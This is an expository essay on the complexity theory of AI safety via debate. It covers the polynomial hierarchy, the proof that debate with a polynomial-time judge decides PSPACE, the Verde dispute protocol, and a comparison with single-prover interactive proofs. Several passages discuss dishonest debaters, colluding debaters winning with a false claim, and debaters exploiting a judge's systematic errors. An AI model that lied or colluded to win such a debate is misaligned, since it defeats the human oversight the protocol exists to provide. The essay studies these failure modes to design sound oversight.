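So far Alice has always argued for yes, and the judge has ruled no when she failed. In a one-turn debate about SAT, the judge rules no if Alice doesn't produce a satisfying assignment. If Alice plays optimally, her failure proves that there is none, but the judge can't distinguish this from a weak Alice failing to find one that exists.

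Lechner and colleagues describe a protocol in which one debater, the Proposer, chooses an answer and defends it, speaking first whichever answer it is. The Responder has the last word. For the Proposer to have a winning strategy exactly when its answer is right, both the yes answers and the no answers need a condition that begins with "there is". With $2n$ statements, this limits the protocol to

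$$\Sigma_{2n}\mathrm{P} \cap \Pi_{2n}\mathrm{P}$$

The same requirement with a single statement gives the problems for which both answers have short certificates. One of them is deciding whether a number has a prime factor below some bound, because the list of its prime factors proves either answer. SAT is probably not one of them, because nobody knows a short certificate that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

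One more turn removes the difficulty. Every problem in $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ is also in $\Sigma_{n+1}\mathrm{P} \cap \Pi_{n+1}\mathrm{P}$, again because the judge can ignore a statement. A Proposer defending the claim "this formula has no satisfying assignment" can open with an empty statement and let the Responder try to produce a satisfying assignment.

### What a collapse would mean

Complexity theorists conjecture that every level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below. If some level $\Sigma_i\mathrm{P}$ equalled its counterpart $\Pi_i\mathrm{P}$, all higher levels would equal it too. The hierarchy would *collapse* to level $i$, and a debate with any fixed number of turns above $i$ could decide only the problems that a debate with $i$ turns can decide.

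The simplest case is P = NP, where the hierarchy collapses to P. In a two-turn debate, once Alice's statement $x$ is fixed, whether Bob has a winning reply is an NP question. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program can answer that question, so a judge that runs the program doesn't need Bob's turn. This leaves a one-turn debate, and the same step removes Alice's turn.

The judge does more work each time a turn is removed. If the method for NP problems takes $N^c$ steps on an input of length $N$, a judge that took $t$ steps needs roughly $t^c$ after one turn is removed and $t^{c^k}$ after $k$ are removed. This is still polynomial for a fixed $k$, but if the number of turns grows with the length of the question, the exponent grows too and the bound is no longer polynomial. So even a proof that P = NP would not immediately make long debates redundant.

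Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that a less drastic collapse, to the second level of the hierarchy, would follow if polynomial-size circuits could solve SAT. Two turns would then be as powerful as any larger fixed number. Most theorists take this as a reason to doubt that such circuits exist. The corresponding collapse has been proved for single-prover interactive proofs, where any constant number of rounds can be reduced to two messages.

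### Why a fixed number of turns probably misses PSPACE

Every level of the hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, but Arora and Barak explain why no fixed number of turns is likely to cover all of PSPACE. If a debate with seven turns, for example, could decide a PSPACE-complete problem such as the truth of quantified Boolean formulas, then seven turns would be enough to decide every problem in PSPACE, and the hierarchy would collapse to level seven.

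This is an argument from a conjecture. A proof that no fixed number of turns is enough would also separate P from PSPACE.

Counting illustrates the gap. Seinosuke Toda proved that being able to count a formula's satisfying assignments exactly is enough to decide every problem in the hierarchy. If a debate of fixed length could check such counts, the hierarchy would again collapse. Approximate counts are easier, and Fortnow describes Stockmeyer's method for estimating the count to within, for example, 1%, using a solver for second-level problems. Three turns are enough to debate what estimate the method gives.

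### When a debate stops too early

Two turns would be enough in the holiday debate if the judge could correctly rank any pair of destinations. Alice would name a place and Bob would name a better one if there were one, so Alice could win only by naming the best. But the judge in the example forgets the passport, so the winner changes from Bob to Alice and back to Bob. The judge may feel sure at each point. That is why Irving and colleagues end the debate when a debater resigns rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

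One proposed check is to ask for the judge's opinion at different points in the debate. If the opinion still swings between the two sides near the end, the debate is too short or isn't working. A steady opinion is weaker evidence that the debate is long enough and working, because a judge who ignores the arguments would also have a steady opinion.

Some questions need more turns than is practical. A judge forced to name a winner at the turn limit would reward whoever happened to be ahead. Irving and colleagues would instead let a debater win by admitting ignorance, if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate may last 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question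 was answerable; otherwise, Alice has shown that the outcome depends on longer lines of play.

Long lines of play do not establish this. Professional Go games very rarely last more than 400 moves, although Tromp and Farnebäck constructed artificial ones that last over $10^{47}$. Irving and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two small game trees. Max wants a high final score, Min wants a low one, and the claim is that the score under optimal play is at most 4. The trees contain paths three moves long, but the debate allows only two.

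- In one tree, Min can always steer the game to an ending worth 4 or 2 within two moves. The claim is true, the longer paths make no difference, and a plea of ignorance fails.
- In the other, the score under optimal play is 5, so the claim is false, but Max cannot prove that in two moves. Max can still move towards the long path. Min's only way off it is an ending worth 10, which is worse for Min, so the debate runs out with the game unfinished. Max has justified the verdict "undecided".

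The same rule could apply to the choice of holiday. Alice may argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes incomparable.

The standard for justified ignorance is hard to set. If it is too lenient, debaters do best by always claiming that nothing can be known for certain, and whoever runs the debates will notice the lack of answers. If it is too strict, the error can go unnoticed, because Bob cannot win by pointing out that Alice gave a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance.

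## Proving that debate with a polynomial-time judge decides PSPACE

With a fixed number of turns, debate covers one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, up to some polynomial, debate covers exactly PSPACE. Half of this is Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues, by which every problem $L$ in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge $H$ with

$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

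If the right answer is no, the opposite condition holds, with "there is" and "for every" swapped throughout and $H=0$. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two conditions are complementary for any judge, so exactly one debater can force a win.

The other half of the result is that no such debate decides a problem outside PSPACE. Both halves are much older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers trying to convince a polynomial-time verifier back to *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), which gave a general theory of computations that mix "there is" and "for every" steps.

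### Alternating machines

An ordinary program has one possible next step at any moment. A nondeterministic program may have several, and it accepts its input if at least one sequence of steps ends in acceptance, so all its choices are "there is" choices. The alternating machine of Chandra and colleagues also has "for every" choices, where every possible next step must lead to acceptance.

At any moment the machine is in some configuration, which is a complete record of its internal state, the contents of its memory and its reading positions. The value of a configuration $c$ depends on the configurations $d$ that can follow it:

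$$v(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \text{ accepts}\\ 0 & \text{if } c \text{ rejects}\\ 1 \text{ if some } v(d)=1,\text{ else } 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is existential}\\ 1 \text{ if every } v(d)=1,\text{ else } 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is universal}\end{cases}$$

The machine accepts if its starting configuration has value 1. Chandra and colleagues also allow negating configurations, which reverse the value of the next one, and prove that these add no power. Swapping the two roles from that point on has the same effect, as with "not" in Hintikka's game. Runs that never end would need a third value, but a machine with a time limit can count its steps and reject when time runs out.

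The value of the starting configuration is also the result of a game in which Alice chooses the next step at existential configurations and Bob chooses it at universal ones. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the model as a game with two computationally unlimited players and a referee. On a question of length $n$, the players take turns for $m(n)$ rounds and write $\ell(n)$ bits in each, then the referee reads the transcript and names the winner. Because $m$ and $\ell$ are polynomials, this is the debate game.

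An alternating machine can carry out a debate by choosing the statements bit by bit and then running the judge's program. Conversely, a judge can simulate an alternating machine along the path that Alice and Bob have chosen. If one player has two choices in a row, the other makes a statement in between that the judge ignores. Debate can therefore decide exactly the problems that alternating machines solve in polynomial time. It remains to show that these are the problems in PSPACE.

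### Why debate reaches nothing beyond PSPACE

The search that decides Hintikka's game in a finite model also works for debate. A program tries every possible transcript, reusing the same memory for each. Suppose a debate has 20 statements of 100 bits each. There are $2^{2000}$ possible transcripts, but the program writes down only one at a time. It runs the judge on that transcript, records the winner, erases the judge's working memory and changes the last bit. Once it has the results for both values of a bit, it keeps the result that is better for the player who chose that bit and moves back to the previous bit.

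For each of the 2,000 bits, the program stores the current value and at most one earlier result. That takes at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, plus the judge's working memory. The working memory is polynomial too, because a program cannot write to more memory cells than it takes steps. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but PSPACE puts no limit on time. In general, Chandra and colleagues prove that an alternating computation of $T$ steps needs memory at most proportional to $T$.

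The same search finds each player's best move, so a debater with polynomial memory and unlimited time can play optimally. More powerful debaters would not let a polynomial-time judge decide any more problems.

The search also removes the difficulty of certifying both yes and no answers. A program that decides a PSPACE problem can reverse its output without using more memory, so the problem with yes and no answers swapped is also in PSPACE. With polynomially many turns, a debater who always speaks first can therefore defend whichever answer is right.

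### A debate for every problem in PSPACE

For the other direction, let $M$ be a program that decides $L$ using $S$ bits of memory. It has at most $2^m$ configurations, where $m$ is roughly proportional to $S$. Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, assumes for convenience that $M$ erases its memory before stopping, so that there is only one accepting configuration. The answer to a question is then yes exactly when $M$ goes from its starting configuration to the accepting one within $2^m$ steps. Alice and Bob can debate this as follows.

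1. *Claim.* Alice claims that $M$ gets from configuration $C$ to configuration $D$ within $2^i$ steps. At first, $i=m$, $C$ is the starting configuration and $D$ the accepting one.
2. *Midpoint.* Alice names a configuration $E$. She now claims that $M$ gets from $C$ to $E$ within $2^{i-1}$ steps, and from $E$ to $D$ within another $2^{i-1}$.
3. *Challenge.* Bob picks one of these halves, which becomes the new claim.
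4. *Check.* After $m$ rounds the claim covers at most one step, and the judge checks it against the rules of $M$.

We prove by induction that Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her claim is true. This holds for a claim about a single step because the judge checks it directly. We now assume it holds for claims about $2^{i-1}$ steps and consider a claim about $2^i$ steps.

- *If the claim is true*, Alice names the configuration that $M$ really passes through halfway. Both halves are true, so she can win whichever one Bob picks.
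- *If the claim is false*, no choice of $E$ makes both halves true, because two true halves would join into a true whole. Bob picks a false half, and Alice has no winning strategy from there. ∎

The debate has about $m$ rounds and each midpoint takes about $S$ bits, so its length is proportional to $S^2$. A program with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about $2^{1000}$ steps, but the debate about it needs only around a thousand midpoints of a thousand bits each. In each round the judge needs to track only the two ends of the disputed stretch and the new midpoint. Irving and colleagues note that, in theory, debate still decides PSPACE when the judge can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time, though they suspect that people would judge less reliably this way.

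The idea of using a midpoint comes from an algorithm that Savitch published in 1970. The algorithm tries every possible midpoint and reuses the memory from the first half when it examines the second. In debate, Alice supplies the midpoint and Bob selects which half to examine, so the judge doesn't have to search.

Feigenbaum calls the link between PSPACE and these games extremely robust. For example, the class of problems the games decide is still PSPACE if coin tosses replace Bob's choices. This variation is close to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which concerns proofs with a single prover.

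### The same debate as a quantified Boolean formula

The proof of Theorem 1 in "AI safety via debate" is only two sentences long, because it starts from a textbook theorem about quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula is itself a small debate. Alice sets the "there is" variables, Bob sets the "for every" variables, and the judge evaluates what remains. Bun gives this one as an exercise:

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\;\; (x_1 \wedge y_1) \vee (x_2 \wedge y_2)$$

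The formula is false, since Bob can set both of his variables to false and neither bracket can then be true.

To prove that these formulas can express every PSPACE problem, one writes the midpoint debate as a formula. Let $\Psi_i(C,D)$ stand for "$M$ gets from $C$ to $D$ within $2^i$ steps". The obvious attempt is

$$\Psi_i(C,D) = \exists E\;\big(\Psi_{i-1}(C,E) \wedge \Psi_{i-1}(E,D)\big)$$

This formula is correct but too long, because it contains two copies of the shorter formula. After 20 levels, there are 1,048,576 copies of the formula for a single step. The formula has no "for every", so deciding whether it is true is a SAT problem, and anyone who overlooks its length appears to have proved that NP equals PSPACE. Mennicke (2025), in *Polynomial Space and Games*, lets students make this mistake.

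The solution is to let Bob choose the half, so that the shorter formula appears only once:

$$\Psi_i(C,D) = \exists E\;\forall X\,\forall Y\;\Big[\big((X{=}C \wedge Y{=}E) \vee (X{=}E \wedge Y{=}D)\big) \rightarrow \Psi_{i-1}(X,Y)\Big]$$

Bob picks the first half by setting $X=C$ and $Y=E$, or the second by setting $X=E$ and $Y=D$. If he names any other pair, the condition before the arrow is false, which makes the whole bracket true, and he loses. Each level now adds only a part proportional to the size of a configuration, so the full formula has length proportional to $m^2$, whereas without Bob, Alice would in effect have to write out the entire run.

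A polynomial-time program can write this formula for any question $q$, so deciding the truth of quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-hard. The depth-first search shows that the problem is also in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete. Theorem 1 follows because the judge can translate $q$ into its formula, read the debaters' statements as values for the variables, and evaluate the result. Fortnow says that Stockmeyer and Meyer proved the completeness result before the theory of alternation existed, and did not realise at the time that they had found a new way of looking at memory.

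### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are below some number. For example, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she must divide her count between the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob picks |
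|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that her counts added up in every round and tests one number, 15, for primality. Alice loses because 15 is 3 × 5.

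Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes from 0 to 7, but Bob would have challenged that count. If her counts for the halves had not added up to her count for the whole, the judge would have ruled against her at once. Her only winning strategy is to start with six and give true counts at every step.

For numbers of up to $n$ bits, the debate takes $n$ halvings. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cited in 2018 takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps. With $n = 100$, the direct method takes roughly $10^{15}$ steps, while the judge does 100 additions and one primality test.

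### More turns or longer messages

The same protocol settles disputes about long simulations, such as a physical model that a computer advances step by step. If the simulation has 1,048,576 steps, 20 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Alice can instead state many intermediate results, or checkpoints, at once. If she gives 1,024 evenly spaced checkpoints, counting the final state, Bob can pick a stretch of 1,024 steps. A second list of 1,024 checkpoints within that stretch then narrows the dispute to a single step.

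| Stages | Parts per stage | Statements by both debaters | New states Alice has to write down | Bits Bob needs for his choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 124 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 4 | 2,046 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

Bob must pick one step out of 1,048,576 in every version, so his choices always take 20 bits in total. Using fewer turns increases only the total length of Alice's messages.

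*Finishing the Time-space lower bounds for SAT and Savitch's Theorem* (Chen, 2025) states the general rule for programs with very little memory. If a run takes $n^d$ steps, Alice can write about $n^x$ checkpoints and Bob can choose an interval between them with about $\log n$ bits, which leaves $n^{d-x}$ steps. A fixed number of stages is therefore enough for any polynomial number of steps, but not for exponentially many. Splitting a run of $2^{100}$ steps into four equal stages would take $2^{25}$ checkpoints per stage, or about 34 million, and this number grows exponentially as the exponent 100 increases. To keep statements polynomial in length, the number of turns has to grow with the length of the question.

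*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking outsourced computing, already makes this trade-off in practice. It handles the case where a customer hires two providers to train the same AI model and gets two different results. Both providers send short fingerprints of their checkpoints to a referee, who finds the first point where they differ. The providers then rerun the stretch before it with closer checkpoints until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step, and then to one operation within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation.

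An earlier protocol by Canetti and others found the disagreement by repeated halving. Arun and colleagues instead have the providers send fewer than 100 fingerprints at once, because fingerprints are so short that a longer message is more efficient than an extra round. With 20 saved checkpoints per stage, the providers have to rerun less than 6% of the training after a dispute, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100, they rerun less than 1.1% but need a few terabytes. Fingerprints are reliable only if the providers have limited computing power. The theorem's debaters have unlimited computing power and could find two states with the same fingerprint, so they have to write their states out in full.

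Irving and colleagues also apply halving to ordinary arguments. A debater can state the conclusion of the first half of a long chain of reasoning, and the debate turns to whichever half is in dispute. A chain of 1,000 inferences would take about ten such choices, provided that each intermediate conclusion can be stated in a way the judge can follow. This condition can be hard to meet even for simple statistics. To dispute the mean of a million survey answers, the debaters would halve the data about 20 times, and each time they would have to describe the subset in terms the judge understands.

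### Go, and games with no turn limit

Games fit the theorem most directly. Two debaters who disagree about whether the first player can win at Go can settle it by playing the game. The judge checks that they follow the rules and counts the score, which even a novice can do without understanding the moves. One game is conclusive if both debaters play perfectly, but only evidence if they are strong but imperfect players.

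As with checkers, this works for boards of any size only if the number of moves has a polynomial limit. Mennicke lists Go with the Japanese ko rule and chess without the 50-move rule among the games that are EXP-complete on boards of growing size. The ko rule forbids immediately retaking in a way that restores the previous position, and the 50-move rule declares a draw after 50 moves without progress. Positions in these games still fit into polynomial memory, but a game can last for exponentially many moves.

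Chandra and colleagues prove the general result that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit solve exactly the problems in EXP. One direction of the proof again uses a debate. A table can record the run of an exponential-time program, with row $t$ showing the contents of the memory after $t$ steps. Each symbol depends on only four neighbouring symbols in the row above.

Alice claims that a certain cell contains the accepting state. She names the four symbols above it, and Bob disputes one of them. They repeat this with the disputed symbol, moving up a row each time, until they reach the top row, which contains the question, so the judge can check the last claim directly. They need to remember only a row number, a column number and a few symbols, but they may have to go through exponentially many rows. Halving the range of rows at each step would be faster, but Alice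 could not write down the middle row, because a row can be exponentially long.

For the opposite direction, a program with exponential time can list every configuration of the alternating machine, mark those that already accept or reject, and keep working out the values of the others until nothing changes. Alternation thus moves each class up one level, from P to PSPACE for time and from PSPACE to EXP for memory. A polynomial-time judge does not have time for exponentially many turns, so the result for memory does not extend what debate can decide.

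### Where each assumption enters the proof

The proof assumes polynomial limits on memory, the number of turns and the length of statements. It also assumes that the debaters play perfectly and can compute exponentially long runs, that the judge suits the problem and makes no errors, and that each step of the computation is deterministic.

The proof relies on *perfect play* when Alice names the true midpoint and when Bob picks a false half. If Bob answers her claim of seven primes by disputing the range from 0 to 7, where her count of four is correct, she can tell the truth from then on and win even though her total is false. If Bob picks a false half 99% of the time, independently in each round, he has an 82% chance of getting through 20 halvings without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play close to optimally will still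 try to be honest, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

The judge matters at the start, where the rules of $M$ have to be the rules for this problem, and again at the final check. The verdict depends entirely on that check, so one systematic error by the judge can reverse it. Suppose the judge correctly decides whether each number below 16 is prime, except for 9, which it takes to be prime. Alice can claim seven primes and put the extra one at 9, and Bob can't refute her. If she claims the correct number, six, Bob can lead the debate to 9 and win. Optimal play therefore gives the judge's count of primes, which is seven.

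Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits debate. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. The proof covers only a judge who makes no errors, so it does not show how many errors would be tolerable.

The proof needs *deterministic steps* to replace "$M$ answers yes" with "$M$ can get from the start to acceptance". The midpoint debate establishes only that some run leads from $C$ to $D$. A deterministic program has just one run from $C$, so if it can reach $D$, it does. In a simulation with random events, a possible run may not be the one that happens. If each step is the toss of a fair coin, Alice can claim that 20 tosses all came up heads, and Bob can't object to any single step, even though the whole run has a probability of one in 1,048,576.

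Fixing the random numbers as part of the question makes the simulation deterministic again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting debate, especially if small changes have large effects. Bob could also present a second plausible run that leads to a different answer, but a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a fair sample.

Computers can also break this assumption by accident. They round the results of arithmetic, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ slightly, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest providers may then disagree, and the referee in Verde would rule that one of them had cheated. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that forces the same order on every machine. The library slowed training by around 60% for a model with about a billion parameters.

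To name the midpoint, Alice must also be able to compute exponentially long runs. If a run has $2^{100}$ steps, an honest Alice has to know what happens after $2^{99}$ of them, and unless the problem has a shortcut, she has to carry them out. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 20,000 years. Bob faces a similar task when he decides which half is false. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) criticise the original framework on this point and replace it with protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps.

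## Choosing one prover or two: debate compared with IP = PSPACE

In debate, two opposing debaters let a judge decide any problem in PSPACE. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a judge can do the same with a single adviser, even if the adviser may lie and has no opponent, as long as the judge can toss coins and turn the question into algebra. Complexity theorists call the adviser the prover and the judge the verifier.

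### A prover, a verifier and a coin

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, define an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with polynomial time and a supply of random bits. They first presented the idea in 1985, the year in which László Babai independently proposed a close variant. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 18*, puts the definition as follows. A problem belongs to the class IP if some verifier meets two conditions:

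- *Completeness.* If the right answer is yes, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness.* If the right answer is no, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

The verifier can make both errors arbitrarily small by repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict. Soundness covers every possible prover, so the verifier need not know anything about the prover and, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark, only has to trust its own coin tosses.

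Suppose the prover claims that two railway maps differ by more than their station names, so that no renaming turns one into the other. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a protocol for this claim:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, shuffles its station names and shows the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which map it came from.

If the maps differ, a strong prover always answers correctly. If they are the same map under different names, the shuffled version gives no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. A false claim passes 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Rao notes that nobody knows a short certificate for such claims.

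If the verifier in an interactive proof tossed no coins, the prover could work out every question in advance and hand over the complete transcript. That transcript would be a certificate the verifier could check alone, so the class would shrink to NP. The judge in a debate doesn't need coins because the transcript shows only that Alice beat one particular series of replies. The judge can't check that Bob could not have found better ones, so the transcript is not a certificate.

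The verifier in the railway example has to hide its coin. In Babai's variant, the Arthur–Merlin game, the prover sees every toss. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that these public coins are enough for every problem in IP, with at most two extra rounds.

At first, nobody knew how far beyond NP interactive proofs could go. According to the timeline in Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006), Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed on 13 December 1989 that a single prover can prove how many satisfying assignments a formula has. By Toda's theorem, it follows that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has a single-prover interactive proof. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their method to PSPACE.

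### Checking a count modulo 97

Their protocol is now called sum-check. It begins by turning a formula into a polynomial that has the same value whenever the variables are 0 (false) or 1 (true). "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$. This step is called arithmetization. The number of satisfying assignments is then the sum of the polynomial over all zeros and ones. For "$x$ or $y$" the count is 3:

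$$\sum_{x=0}^{1}\sum_{y=0}^{1}(x+y-xy)=0+1+1+1=3$$

A verifier could add four terms without help, but 100 variables would give $2^{100}$ terms. The prover therefore does the adding, and the verifier tests the result at random points. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 97, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97.

The prover first sends the sum with $x$ left open. The honest message is

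$$f(X)=\sum_{y=0}^{1}(X+y-Xy)=X+1$$

The verifier checks that $f(0)+f(1)$ equals the claimed count. It then draws a random number $a$ from 0 to 96, substitutes it for $x$, and asks the prover to justify the value $f(a)$ in the same way. The table shows this for an honest prover and for one who claims the count is 4. The random draws are $a=20$ and then $b=5$.

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
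|---|---|---|
| Claimed count | 3 | 4 |
| First message, $f(X)$ | $X+1$ | $2X+1$ |
| Check of $f(0)+f(1)$ | $1+2=3$ | $1+3=4$ |
| Value to justify, $f(20)$ | 21 | 41 |
| Second message, $g(Y)$ | $20-19Y$ | $20+Y$ |
| Check of $g(0)+g(1)$ | $20+1=21$ | $20+21=41$ |
| Value at the second draw, $g(5)$ | $-75$, which is 22 modulo 97 | 25 |
| The verifier's own value of $x+y-xy$ at (20, 5) | 22: accept | 22: reject |

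The liar passes both consistency checks and fails only at the end, when the verifier puts the two random numbers into the original polynomial. No choice of messages would have helped much. The verifier accepts only straight lines here, because the polynomial has degree 1 in each variable. To claim 4, the liar has to send a line other than $X+1$, and two different lines modulo a prime meet in at most one point. The verifier therefore has at most a 1/97 chance of drawing a number at which the false line gives the true value. For $2X+1$ that number is 0. If the verifier draws it, the liar can tell the truth from then on and win. Otherwise the liar has to defend another false value, and the second draw gives at most one more chance in 97. The total probability of escape is at most

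$$\frac{1}{97}+\frac{1}{97}=\frac{2}{97}\approx 2.1\%$$

*Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, proves that a liar escapes with probability at most $dm/p$, where $m$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the degree in each, and $p$ is the prime. The prime must also be larger than any possible count, because the verifier works modulo the prime, and 3 and 100 are equal modulo 97. A formula with 100 variables can have up to $2^{100}$ satisfying assignments, so it needs a prime above $2^{100}$. Even if the degree is 1,000, a liar then escapes with probability below $10^{-24}$.

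### Why coin tosses alone cannot replace Bob

Sum-check resembles the debate about the number of primes below 16, in which Alice split a false total and Bob picked a part to examine. Barrington and Maciel (2000, *Lecture 14*) base their proof of Shamir's theorem on a randomised version of the midpoint game.

Replacing Bob with a coin toss would ruin the debate about primes, though. Alice can put her extra prime in one half of each range and count the other half correctly. Bob knows which half is false, so he can pick it every time. A coin would do so with probability 1/16 over four halvings and $2^{-100}$ over 100.

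In sum-check, nobody has to know where the lie is. A false polynomial of low degree differs from the true one at almost every point, so almost any point the verifier picks will reveal the lie. This is possible because the polynomials can also be evaluated at extra points, such as $x=20$, that have no meaning in the original formula, where a variable can only be true or false.

### From counting to alternating quantifiers

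To cover PSPACE, the protocol has to handle formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. A sum can stand for "there is", since it is positive if at least one term is, and a product for "for every", since it is positive only if all factors are. The polynomial $e(x,y)=xy+(1-x)(1-y)$ is 1 if two bits are equal and 0 if they differ, so

$$\prod_{y=0}^{1}\sum_{x=0}^{1}e(x,y)=1\cdot 1=1 \qquad\qquad \sum_{x=0}^{1}\prod_{y=0}^{1}e(x,y)=0+0=0$$

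The first value is nonzero because "for every $y$ there is an $x$ equal to $y$" is true. Swapping the quantifiers makes the statement false and the value zero.

Products cause two difficulties, which Rao resolves in turn. The first is that the value can be as large as $2^{2^n}$ for $n$ variables, which is too large to write down. The prover therefore names a prime modulo which the value is not zero. If the formula is true, such a prime of manageable length exists, by a result in number theory. If the formula is false, the value is zero modulo every prime, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing the prime.

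The degree is the other difficulty. Each product multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree, so after 20 "for every" steps the prover might have to send more than a million coefficients. But $x^2=x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, so the prover may replace a polynomial $f$ with the straight line that has the same values at those two points:

$$Lf(X)=X\cdot f(1)+(1-X)\cdot f(0)$$

The prover has to justify this replacement in an extra round, where the verifier checks that the line through $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ gives the claimed value and then draws a new random number. After each quantifier, the protocol repeats this round for every variable that is still free. A formula with 100 variables takes about 5,000 such rounds, whereas a debate about it takes 100 one-bit statements.

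Every problem in IP is also in PSPACE. The proof uses the same search through all transcripts as the proof for debate, except that the program averages the results at each of the verifier's coin tosses instead of taking the result worst for Alice at each of Bob's moves. The final value is the best possible prover's probability of convincing the verifier, and the answer is yes if it is at least 2/3.

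### What the second debater changes

Both routes lead to the same class, but they make different demands on the people who use them.

| | Debate | One prover |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the judge has to rely on | the debater on the correct side | only its own coins |
| Randomness | unnecessary | essential; without it the class is NP |
| Form of the claim | any polynomial-time check, as it stands | the check rewritten as a polynomial |
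| What the honest side computes | winning moves | sums over exponentially many cases |
| Errors under ideal play | none | a small probability |
| A fixed number of rounds above two | probably adds power with each turn | adds nothing |

Debate requires that one debater is truthful and that the two systems are equally able and have the right incentives. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say these assumptions may be unrealistic, and they worry especially about assuming a truthful debater. If the debaters collude, a false claim can win, and the transcript looks like that of any other debate. In sum-check, a lying prover fails with high probability whatever its motives. A weak or uncooperative prover also fails, even when the claim is true, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false. To show that, the prover has to prove the opposite claim, which is possible for every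 problem in PSPACE.

The verifier in the proof of IP = PSPACE needs the formula itself to evaluate it algebraically at points such as $x=20$, so the proof does not carry over when the final check is a person's opinion. Debate still works in that case because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions.

A debate can require less computation than sum-check. Suppose Alice claims that a formula with 100 variables has no satisfying assignment. In a debate, Bob only has to search for one. In sum-check, the prover has to sum the polynomial over $2^{99}$ assignments before sending the first message, unless the formula allows a shortcut. Bob's search may take just as long in the worst case, but it is much faster than the exact count when a satisfying assignment is easy to find. Both tasks need only polynomial memory.

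Any public-coin interactive proof with a fixed number of messages can be converted into one with two, because the prover and the verifier can often swap turns. Suppose the prover sends a 10-bit message, and the verifier then tosses coins for a test that the honest prover always passes and that accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. If the verifier runs the test 13 times, this probability falls below $2^{-20}$. The verifier can then toss all the coins first and show them to the prover, because the chance that any of the 1,024 possible messages would pass for a false claim is still below $1{,}024\cdot 2^{-20}$, or about one in a thousand. After the swap, consecutive messages from the same side can be combined, which removes a round.

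Every swap makes the messages longer, so the trick can be used only a fixed number of times. This explains why any constant number of alternations is no more powerful than two, while an unbounded number covers the whole polynomial hierarchy, a contrast Lowd calls surprising in his lecture notes.

The trick does not carry over to debate. Perhaps only one of Bob's $2^{100}$ possible replies refutes Alice's statement, and he can't pick it before he hears her. If fixed-length debates collapsed in this way, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse too. Someone who can run only a few rounds therefore probably gets more from a debate than from a single prover.

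### Tasks with an exact formal check

One prover is the better choice when the whole task is already a formal computation, because the algebra is then available and there is no reason to depend on a second system's honesty.

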